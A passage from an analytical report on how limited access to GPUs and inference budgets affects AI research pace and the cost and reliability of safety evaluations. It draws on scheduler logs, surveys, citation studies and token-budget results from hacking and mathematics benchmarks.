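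Zhou, Elgar and colleagues (2026) report in *Hyperion* that jobs on the University of South Carolina's cluster waited an average of 3.36 hours, based on 15.3 million jobs. This is weak evidence about AI queues today, because most of the cluster's nodes have no GPUs and the records go back to its opening in 2017. The time of submission was the best predictor of the wait. Jobs tended to start sooner when few paper or grant deadlines were near, so researchers may wait longest when they are most pressed for time.

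Large jobs also waited much longer than small ones on most of the US national machines that Simakov and colleagues studied between 2011 and 2017. Schedulers typically kept 80% to 90% of the nodes in use and held some of the rest for large jobs. The GPU section of Comet, a machine in San Diego, would have needed 61% more nodes to start 95% of queued jobs immediately, and the GPU section of Bridges, in Pittsburgh, would have needed 13% more. Stanford's GPU machine, XStream, already had over three times as many nodes as it needed to do this.

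### Queues inside companies

Company clusters have queues too, and large training jobs often get priority. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters, with a total of 24,000 A100s, that Meta's researchers shared. Average utilisation was 83% on one and 85% on the other, and any downtime led to excessive queueing. Each project had a GPU quota. Once a job had run for two hours, a higher-priority job could take its GPUs, and large jobs usually had the highest priority.

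The largest runs on Meta's main cluster therefore waited less than average, the reverse of the pattern at Princeton. Over 90% of jobs fitted on one server, but they used less than 10% of the GPU time. Many were for development or model evaluation. Large jobs that failed also interrupted some of these small jobs when they restarted. One job with 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times.

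Shanghai AI Laboratory gave evaluation low priority, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), which covers two clusters with 4,704 A100s in total from March to August 2023. The laboratory reserved most GPUs for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and ran evaluations on the spare capacity. Evaluations waited longer than any other type of job, although they were short and typically needed fewer than four GPUs. On one cluster, they made up 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining used 94.0%.

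Many of these evaluations tested partly trained models to guide further training, so we can learn little from them about safety testing. But they do show that a job needing very little compute can still wait longest if managers rank it below everything else.

Microsoft's cluster had much shorter queues in 2017. In one of its larger groups, 10% of single-GPU jobs waited at least ten minutes, compared with 25% of jobs that used more than four GPUs. None of these logs comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the newest are from 2024, before the compute shortage of 2026. Researchers at those companies may wait longer or shorter times than Meta's did.

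### What the logs leave out

A scheduler log doesn't show when a researcher abandoned an experiment because the queue was too long, or redesigned a project to fit on one GPU. At Princeton, 95% of jobs requested a single GPU. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that the long waits for multi-GPU jobs discourage people from requesting more. They also note that many programs are hard to split across GPUs, and the log doesn't show how to distinguish between these two explanations.

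Scheduler logs also leave out the work before the first job. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a research student without a prepared software environment needs one to three business days to get a first experiment running. This rough estimate comes from one Australian university, RMIT, and includes time spent waiting for access to a machine.

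Logs can't show whether the lost rounds mattered. A researcher who completes 13 rounds instead of 90 may find the answer in the tenth, or write a paper while waiting. But if the answer takes 50 rounds, a 48-hour wait before each one turns 17 days of work into nearly four months. Researchers' own reports are better evidence of which case is more common.

### Better scheduling or more chips

Sheinberg and colleagues argue that better scheduling and GPU sharing could recover much of the capacity that clusters leave idle. They suggest predicting running times from past jobs instead of relying on users' estimates, and running several small jobs on one GPU. Three-quarters of jobs never used more than 20% of a GPU's memory and averaged less than 20% of its compute, so many could probably share, although a job that runs out of memory can disrupt the others on its GPU. They did not build or simulate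 such a scheduler.

The possible gain is smaller than a utilisation of 29% suggests, partly because utilisation figures measure different things:

| Cluster | What the figure measures | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 2024 | Average share of processing units active | 29% |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2023 | Median share of processing units active | About 40% |
| Microsoft, 2017 | Average share of time that GPUs assigned to jobs were busy | 52% |
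| Academic AI cluster, 2026 | Share of time that GPUs in longer jobs were active | 61% |
| Meta, 2023–24 | Cluster utilisation, as Meta reports it | 83% and 85% |
| Jean Zay's H100 section, October 2025 | Average share of capacity assigned to jobs | Over 90% |

Shanghai's clusters spent most of their GPU time on pretraining. Their median utilisation was 97% and 99% by the usual monitoring measure, but only about 40% of the processing units were active. A realistic target for Princeton's mixed workload is therefore probably far below 100%.

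Counting jobs also exaggerates the waste. About 18% of Princeton's jobs never used their GPU, but most of these lasted less than a minute, and together they took up only 2.8% of the reserved GPU time. A third of the single-GPU jobs that ran for more than eight hours kept over half of the GPU's processing units active on average, which would make them harder to combine.

Some direct evidence suggests that scheduling can speed up evaluation. In a coding test at Shanghai AI Laboratory, the GPU sat idle for almost half the running time while software loaded the model and checked the programs the model had written. The laboratory separated these steps from the GPU work and spread the tests more evenly across its GPUs, which let it finish a set of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast without adding chips.

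The case for more hardware is stronger where jobs need many GPUs at once or the cluster is already full of demanding work. Sharing may free GPUs one at a time in different servers, where a large job can't easily use them. Microsoft's scheduler reduced waits by spreading large jobs over more servers, but this lowered GPU utilisation, which averaged 44% for 16-GPU jobs on two servers and 29% on eight. Kokolis and colleagues report that capacity limited output at Meta more than a lack of work did.

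Extra capacity, whether from new chips or better scheduling, shortens queues most when a cluster is nearly full. In a simple textbook model with one machine, random arrivals and random running times:

average wait = average running time × occupancy ÷ (1 − occupancy)

If jobs run for eight hours on average and the machine is occupied 95% of the time, the average wait is 152 hours. Adding 10% capacity lowers occupancy to about 86% and the wait to about 51 hours. A cluster with many GPUs has shorter waits at the same occupancy, but waits there also rise steeply as the cluster fills up. The improvement from added capacity lasts only while demand stays the same, and shorter queues may lead researchers to submit experiments they had been holding back.

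## What surveys and publication records show about research pace

In a survey, researchers can report experiments they delayed, changed or gave up. Publication records show how much compute went into finished work and how often others cited it. Neither measures pace directly, because nobody can observe how fast the same people would have worked with more chips.

### How many GPUs researchers have

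The most detailed count comes from a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The survey ran from 12 to 29 July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was sent to members of the field's main professional association and shared on Twitter. Of the 312 respondents, 38.5% were students and about a quarter worked in industry.

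For one question, respondents estimated how many GPUs "or equivalent accelerators" they could use, and heads of groups gave the average per researcher. Of the 229 people who answered, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people, or 6.6%, had more than 100 each, and together they had access to 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs counted. They had an average of about 640 GPUs each, compared with seven or eight for everyone else.

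The 85.6% figure depends on very few answers. The largest was 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of the total, and colleagues who shared a cluster may have counted the same chips twice. The finding that most people had fewer than eight GPUs is more reliable because no single answer can change it much. Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between academia and industry. The main gap was between a few people with very large clusters and everyone else.

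When asked whether a lack of compute had left them "unable to run experiments important for one of your projects" in the last year, 57.4% of survey respondents said yes and 36.2% said no. Researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs but reported the least trouble running experiments, so the number of GPUs alone doesn't show whether researchers have enough for their work.

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). They asked what one person could use for an experiment or project, not what a whole laboratory owned. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could keep four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud compute. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of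 five or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues found respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people frustrated by a shortage may have been more likely to reply.

### Pre-training on academic hardware

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to pre-train well-known models on this kind of hardware. They timed a few training steps for each model and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original run. They kept the original training recipe and changed only how the software used the chips, for example by splitting the model's working data between GPUs to save memory.

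Pythia-1B is an open language model with one billion parameters. Training it on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best ones. Its developers originally trained it on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days.

The table shows the best times for five Pythia models on four A100s. The last column divides a year by the training time.

| Parameters | Days on four A100s | Full runs in a year |
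|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | About 120 |
| 410 million | 12 | 30 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 20 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 5 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 2 |

A controlled experiment usually needs at least two runs, one with the change being tested and one without. With four A100s, a researcher could therefore make about ten comparisons a year at one billion parameters, two at 2.8 billion and one at 6.9 billion, assuming no waits for GPUs and no failed runs to repeat. Four H100s would cut the time for the largest model to 69 days, but four RTX 3090s, a cheaper desktop GPU, would take nearly five years.

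Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the whole field loses when small groups can't run such comparisons. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. About three years later, more careful experiments showed that the objective had contributed less than they had thought. The example doesn't show that a shortage of compute caused the delay.

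### Compute, data or people

Researchers who have too few chips may still be held back more by something else. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resource Democratization* by surveying US researchers in spring and summer 2022. They collected addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals and for 3,894 people in industry. They received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. If they wrote to everyone on their lists, fewer than 2% replied.

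Respondents rated how much different factors had mattered to the success of their most significant recent project. 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings don't show which resource was scarce, since a project can depend heavily on compute that its researchers already have.

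About half of respondents said that if their project's budget doubled, they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

Gelles and colleagues also asked how often, over the past two years, respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned projects because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. Compute mattered more for revisions. 76% had revised a project at least "sometimes" because they didn't have enough compute, about as often as for lack of researchers.

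Heavy users of compute were much more worried about future access, especially those in academia. According to CSET's summary of the survey, they were also more likely to make compute their top budget priority. An average over all AI researchers can therefore hide a severe shortage among those who train large models.

The survey also predates the rapid growth in spending on large language models. In 2022, academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, though the academics may have used slower GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that by 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models and Epoch AI identified none from academia. Both findings can be true because most researchers don't build notable models.

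There is less evidence about safety researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Because the interviews were about hiring, their emphasis on people doesn't show that compute was plentiful. One suggestion was to give trainees access to shared clusters, where they could practise working on large codebases.

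Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports a survey on the biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. Limitations of human feedback came first with 30%, followed by evaluation challenges with 24%, gaps in theory with 22%, and compute and resources with 15%. Prolific recruits people to provide human feedback, so it has a commercial interest in the top answer. The categories also overlap, since a team that can't afford a large enough test could call that an evaluation challenge.

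People who test new models for dangerous abilities describe a more direct limit. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share one connection to an unreleased model, and that the developer limits how many requests it accepts. Some testers have days for work that used to get weeks. More GPUs of their own wouldn't help, because the model runs on the developer's chips. These testers' accounts don't show how many have the problem, but they are more recent than the surveys and concern safety testing directly.

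### Compute and citations

Publication records cover far more people than surveys do. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, analysed 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to find the GPUs that each paper listed, after checking its accuracy on 400 papers that people had read. Their measure was:

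GPU capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

For papers that listed several sets of GPUs, the measure counts only the most powerful set. It does not include running time, so eight GPUs count the same whether the experiment took an hour or a month.

The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, and newer chips account for much of the rise. The 2025 median equals the speed of four A100 GPUs, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that a typical academic could use four GPUs. Even in 2025, only 11.7% of papers that reported a GPU count listed nine or more.

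GPU capability was much more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capability had 84% to 90% of the total but received 27% to 32% of the citations. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year and conference. Papers with ten times as much GPU capability ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. On that estimate, papers that used 400 A100s would rank about seven points above similar papers that used four. Adding GPU capability to the statistical model increased the share of variation in citation ranks that it explained by less than half a percentage point.

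These results may understate the connection because papers often report their compute incompletely or inaccurately, and reporting errors tend to make a real relationship look weaker. Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues studied gave both the type and number of GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the GPU counts in papers on foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks, with what first authors reported in a survey. For the 140 papers with both figures, 46% of the first authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated and 15% reported using fewer. Some papers did not count experiments that were left out of the final version.

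Hao and colleagues found a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one between total computing speed and citations. They also compared accepted papers with rejected and withdrawn ones at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Accepted papers had used more GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar. This comparison therefore does not fully support their conclusion that more GPU power leads to a higher chance of publication in top venues.

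Citation counts are a poor measure of research pace because they reflect how much attention a finished paper received, not how long the work took or which experiments its authors had to leave out.

### Selection bias

Groups that win compute often have other advantages, so they might have published more than other groups even without it. This selection bias can make compute look useful even when it has no effect.

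Suppose there are 100 research groups. Fifty strong groups publish six papers a year each and 50 ordinary groups publish two, and extra compute makes no difference to either. A review panel gives allocations to 40 of the strong groups and 10 of the ordinary ones. The averages are:

with an allocation: (40 × 6 + 10 × 2) ÷ 50 = 5.2 papers

without an allocation: (10 × 6 + 40 × 2) ÷ 50 = 2.8 papers

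The groups with allocations publish 86% more, entirely because the panel chose stronger groups. Comparing equally strong groups would remove the difference, but publication databases don't record strength. Researchers can use past citations or university rankings instead, though these capture only part of it.

Use of US computing facilities is similarly concentrated. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the official category for those with the most research activity, made up 71% of users of the national machines and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Drawing partly on their own experience, they suggest investigating whether this concentration reinforces itself. A rich university can offer its researchers help writing proposals and time off teaching, which could make it easier to win grants. Those grants could then pay for equipment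 that helps win more.

Peer review can also hide a real benefit of compute, because databases of conference papers leave out rejected papers. If a paper with few experiments needs an unusually good idea to be accepted, the accepted papers that used little compute will have better ideas on average than those that used a lot. They may then earn as many citations, even if more compute would have improved every one of them. The weak association that Chen and colleagues found could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of compute's contribution.

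A natural experiment would provide better evidence. It needs a change in access unrelated to the quality of the researchers, such as a lottery for surplus GPU time, a long breakdown at one of two similar facilities, or a cut-off score that separates nearly identical proposals. The cut-off method would be hard to use for ACCESS's September 2024 Maximize round, because the average project got 90% of what it asked for and few strong proposals would have narrowly missed out. The January 2026 pause in NAIRR's donated cloud services might be more useful, because it delayed the teams that needed those services for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Researchers could compare those teams' later output with that of similar teams on other machines.

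The rise of deep learning in 2012 suddenly made compute more valuable across the whole field. Gelles and colleagues cite Ahmed and Wahed (2020), who claimed that elite universities have since crowded less prestigious ones out of top AI conferences, partly because of unequal access to compute. The timing fits that explanation, but deep learning also made skilled researchers and large data sets more valuable, and elite universities had more of those too.

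### What 36 training innovations needed

Another way to study the effect of compute is to look at how much successful research has used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

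The table lists the six examples he highlights. The GPU-hours assume an H100 with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second at 25% utilisation.

| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | H100 hours | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into word fragments | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 10 | 23 |
| AdamW | Controls how training adjusts a model's numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 20 | 329 |
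| Transformer | Provides the basic design of most language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 44 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps a model's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 150 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in transformers | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 690 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Splits the memory needed for training across GPUs | Negligible | Negligible | 50,000 |

The experiments for the first five would take about 900 H100 hours, less than a third of the roughly 3,000 hours that ACCESS's smallest tier provides on DeltaAI. ZeRO needed few operations but the equivalent of about 50 H100s at once, because its purpose was to make many GPUs work together. A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these did the same calculations more efficiently, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to show that the results would be the same.

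Barnett estimates that the number of operations an innovation required rose by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that required negligible computation. Hardware capacity rose by a factor of 2.1 a year. Computing per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that requires substantial computation will need 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.1 million H100 hours. That is nearly 50 times the limit of an ACCESS Accelerate award on DeltaAI.

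Barnett also simulated limits on compute by counting the innovations that would have exceeded them. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have blocked about half of the catalogue, as would a cap of eight H100s per developer. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in training methods dramatically.

The simulation could be wrong in either direction. Researchers under a cap would probably run smaller experiments and stop failing ones earlier. If the cap limited only hardware, they could also run the same experiment on fewer chips for longer. An experiment that needs 50 H100-hours takes one hour on 50 chips and just over six hours on eight, although this wouldn't work for an experiment that has to test all 50 chips together. With these adjustments, more innovations would be possible under the cap than Barnett counted.

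But Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each innovation built on, and most later tests on larger models. If a method took ten attempts and the paper describes only the last, developing it could have taken several times as much compute as he estimates. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute went unreported. The catalogue also omits secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and innovations in post-training, the stages that follow pre-training.

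Barnett's 36 innovations all help developers pre-train models, so the results apply directly to capability research and only by analogy to safety research. Some safety methods can also start small. A researcher might use a few hundred GPU-hours to develop a technique for finding concepts inside a model, then test whether it works on larger models.

The analogy is weaker for evaluations of a particular model. Testing whether a new frontier model can break into computer networks requires running that model or one with very similar abilities, because success on a smaller one is weak evidence. The compute needed depends on the model and the length of the tasks. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have fitted within a cap of eight H100s, but we can't infer that half of all useful safety evaluations would.

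### Slower, different or missing research

A shortage of compute can slow research, push researchers towards other questions, or prevent some work. The evidence is better for some of these effects than for others.

Strong evidence shows that a shortage of compute slows individual projects. The training times come from measurements, and scheduler logs show that waits for GPUs can add days. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues took 123 days. An 18-day run for a one-billion-parameter model would take up about 15% of that, and a 71-day run for a 2.8-billion-parameter model would take up more than half. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) quotes an interviewee who finished a project late because they lacked a decent computer and enough storage. How much such delays slow a whole field is much less certain, because researchers can write, read or work on another project while they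 wait.

There is moderate evidence that researchers move to other questions when they lack compute. In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, three-quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised projects for this reason, and one described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, most academics used GPUs to adapt or run existing models or to train small ones, and 17% pre-trained models with fewer than a billion parameters. Most wanted to run more expensive experiments.

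Publication records fit this account but don't prove it. Chen and colleagues found that papers on coding models and AI agents listed more GPU capability than papers on grammar or the analysis of opinions in text. Some researchers may have chosen subjects that need less compute because they lacked chips, and others because those subjects interested them. It is also unclear how much the field loses when someone changes subject. The respondent who avoided compute-heavy projects thought there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" in the areas that remained.

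Evidence that a lack of compute prevents research altogether is common but weak, because it depends on what people think would have happened otherwise. *Cyberinfrastructure value* (2022) surveyed users of XSEDE, the predecessor of ACCESS. Of 700 respondents, 63% said they could not have completed their funded work without XSEDE's machines, and 7% said they could have. People who depend on a free service have a reason to stress its importance, and some might have found another machine. Likewise, the 57.4% of NLP researchers who couldn't run an important experiment may have run it later, or another group may have run it.

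This kind of loss is easier to establish for tests of unreleased models, because those tests have a deadline. If a developer gives outside testers a week and a request limit that allows only half of the planned tests, the other half can't inform the release decision, even if someone runs them a month later.

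## How much compute safety evaluations need

Evaluations mainly use inference, so an evaluator can manage with paid access to a model. Safety research often involves training or modifying models too, which may require chips and a copy of the model's weights.

### What an evaluation costs

Developers charge customers for inference by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The count includes the text the model reads, its answers and any reasoning it writes along the way. The cost of an evaluation is:

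cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose testers set 100 tasks, let the model try each one 10 times, allow 10 million tokens per attempt and pay $10 per million tokens. The evaluation costs:

100 × 10 × 10 million × ($10 ÷ 1 million) = $100,000

The evaluation costs $1 million with ten times the token budget. Comparing several models multiplies the number of runs again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 398 tasks, with five runs per task under each of two conditions, for a total of 23,880 runs.

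These sums assume that every attempt uses its whole budget, but many end early. Token prices also vary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt in a set of hacking tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. If the most expensive attempt used all 50 million tokens, AISI paid less than $1.20 per million. The price may be low because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and developers usually charge less for text that a model has just processed. At about $10 each, 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000.

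These sums are large for a university group but small for a frontier developer. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100,000 would rent 50,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's research and development chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied those hours in under four minutes, and the hours for the $1 million version in about 33 minutes. The formula leaves out staff time, the computers that host simulated networks, and any second model that grades the answers.

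### How many attempts are enough

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be well above or below 30%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Successes | Attempts | 95% interval |
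|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% to 49% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 30 | 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 narrows the interval from about 50 percentage points to 18, at ten times the cost.

The rows with no successes matter most for dangerous abilities. Four attempts per problem is normal. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems on which each model gets four runs per problem. A model that fails all four could still have a true success rate of almost 50%. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

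Testers can get a more precise average from one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks than from 1,000 attempts at 100 tasks, because the 100 they chose may be unusually easy or hard. AISI allows for this by resampling both tasks and runs when it calculates its error ranges. Extra attempts don't help if the tasks are too easy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's main set of hacking tests, so the upper limits on their estimated ability remained very uncertain.

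### Larger budgets in hacking tests

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens usually raised the cost of hacking tests without improving the results much, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this had changed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the one before. Newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

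AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI has said the longest task in this set is 12 hours long, so the 14-hour estimate probably extrapolates beyond anything the models attempted. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

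A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed to complete a task with the time a person would need, on 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied widely around this trend.

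The clearest case of a token limit changing an evaluation's result is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 20 million would have recorded that no model could do it. AISI ran its simulated networks with a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

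### Where extra tokens help less

Outside hacking, the benefit of a larger budget depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues compared budgets typical of published evaluations with much larger ones. The table shows the average gain across six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
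| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so one extra solution raises a model's score by about eight percentage points. The gains on the software tests are small partly because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. AISI reports that performance on the same two tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

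Two evaluations with the same token budget can also give different results. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more than one answer raised their scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they were not. Such feedback is realistic when the outside world provides it, as when a program runs or crashes. Splitting the same number of tokens across ten short attempts, rather than using them on one long attempt, raised the success rate on that exam from 42% to 61%, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so a real user would still have to recognise the right answer.

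### A fixed budget and a flexible one

A test that Epoch AI ran in September 2026 shows how much an evaluation can miss when spending is limited. Epoch asked models to settle 68 conjectures, then still open, that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them, so grading was cheap and reliable.

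Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five AI models did on 68 math problems. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two problems, and the whole run cost about $20,000. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around the model. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. Eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. Every successful attempt on the three additional problems cost at least $363, so the $300 limit would have stopped them all. Cost also varied between attempts at the same problem. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each.

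These additional attempts were not a controlled experiment, because Epoch AI changed the setup as well as the budget and tried some problems more often than others. Most of the remaining problems were still unsolved after two to five attempts each. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 3% score in early September therefore described one model with $300 per problem, and it poorly predicted how many problems would still be open two months later.

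### Newer models cost more to test

Falling inference prices do not necessarily make evaluations cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined past token prices with the number of tokens models used on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the price of running the best available models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and wrote much more reasoning.

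If an evaluator spent $20,000 testing one year's best model, these rates imply that testing the next year's best model would cost $60,000 to $360,000. Matching the earlier model's score with a newer, cheaper model would cost only $2,000 to $4,000, but an organisation that tests each new frontier model has to pay the rising price. The range is wide, and the cost of long hacking tests may change at a different rate because the tests behind these rates were mostly short questions.

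Gundlach and colleagues also found that about half of the progress on the science test was associated with higher spending on inference. If a comparison between a new model and an old one doesn't state the cost of each, readers can therefore mistake the effect of higher spending for an improvement in the model.

### Attackers have budgets too

An evaluator with little money can miss a dangerous ability because the model runs out of tokens, or because a rare success doesn't happen in the few attempts available. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success:

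cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in 100 attempts, and each attempt costs $50. A criminal who keeps trying can expect to spend $5,000 per success. An evaluator who spends $500 on ten attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. If the evaluator then reports that the model can't carry out the attack, the developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

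But attackers have limited money too. Most criminals cannot afford an ability that appears only after $200,000 of inference, and they might find it cheaper to hire a skilled person. Failure is also worse for an attacker than for a tester, because it may alert the target. There are limits to what more spending on inference can achieve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, argues in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the gains from extra inference shrink and eventually level off. It estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference.

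This reply supports matching the budget to the attacker, but not using a small budget in every test. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve, while results at low budgets indicate how accessible misuse is. A government's hackers could afford the $200,000. Falling prices also let more people afford expensive abilities. If the cost of an attack fell as fast as the benchmark prices that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the $5,000 success would cost between $500 and $1,000 a year later.

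An evaluator can serve both purposes by reporting the success rate at several budgets and the cost of each. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result and to forecast the results of large runs from smaller ones. This would help evaluators who can't afford to keep raising the budget until the success rate stops rising.

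### Three safety experiments and their costs

Safety research that involves training can use small models. Two studies from Anthropic used AI agents to do this kind of research and reported enough detail to estimate the cost.

In the earlier one, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their strong model had 4 billion parameters and their weak one 0.5 billion, and each training run took less than two hours. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

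gap recovered = (student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct training answers − weak model's score)

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total, and inference and training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

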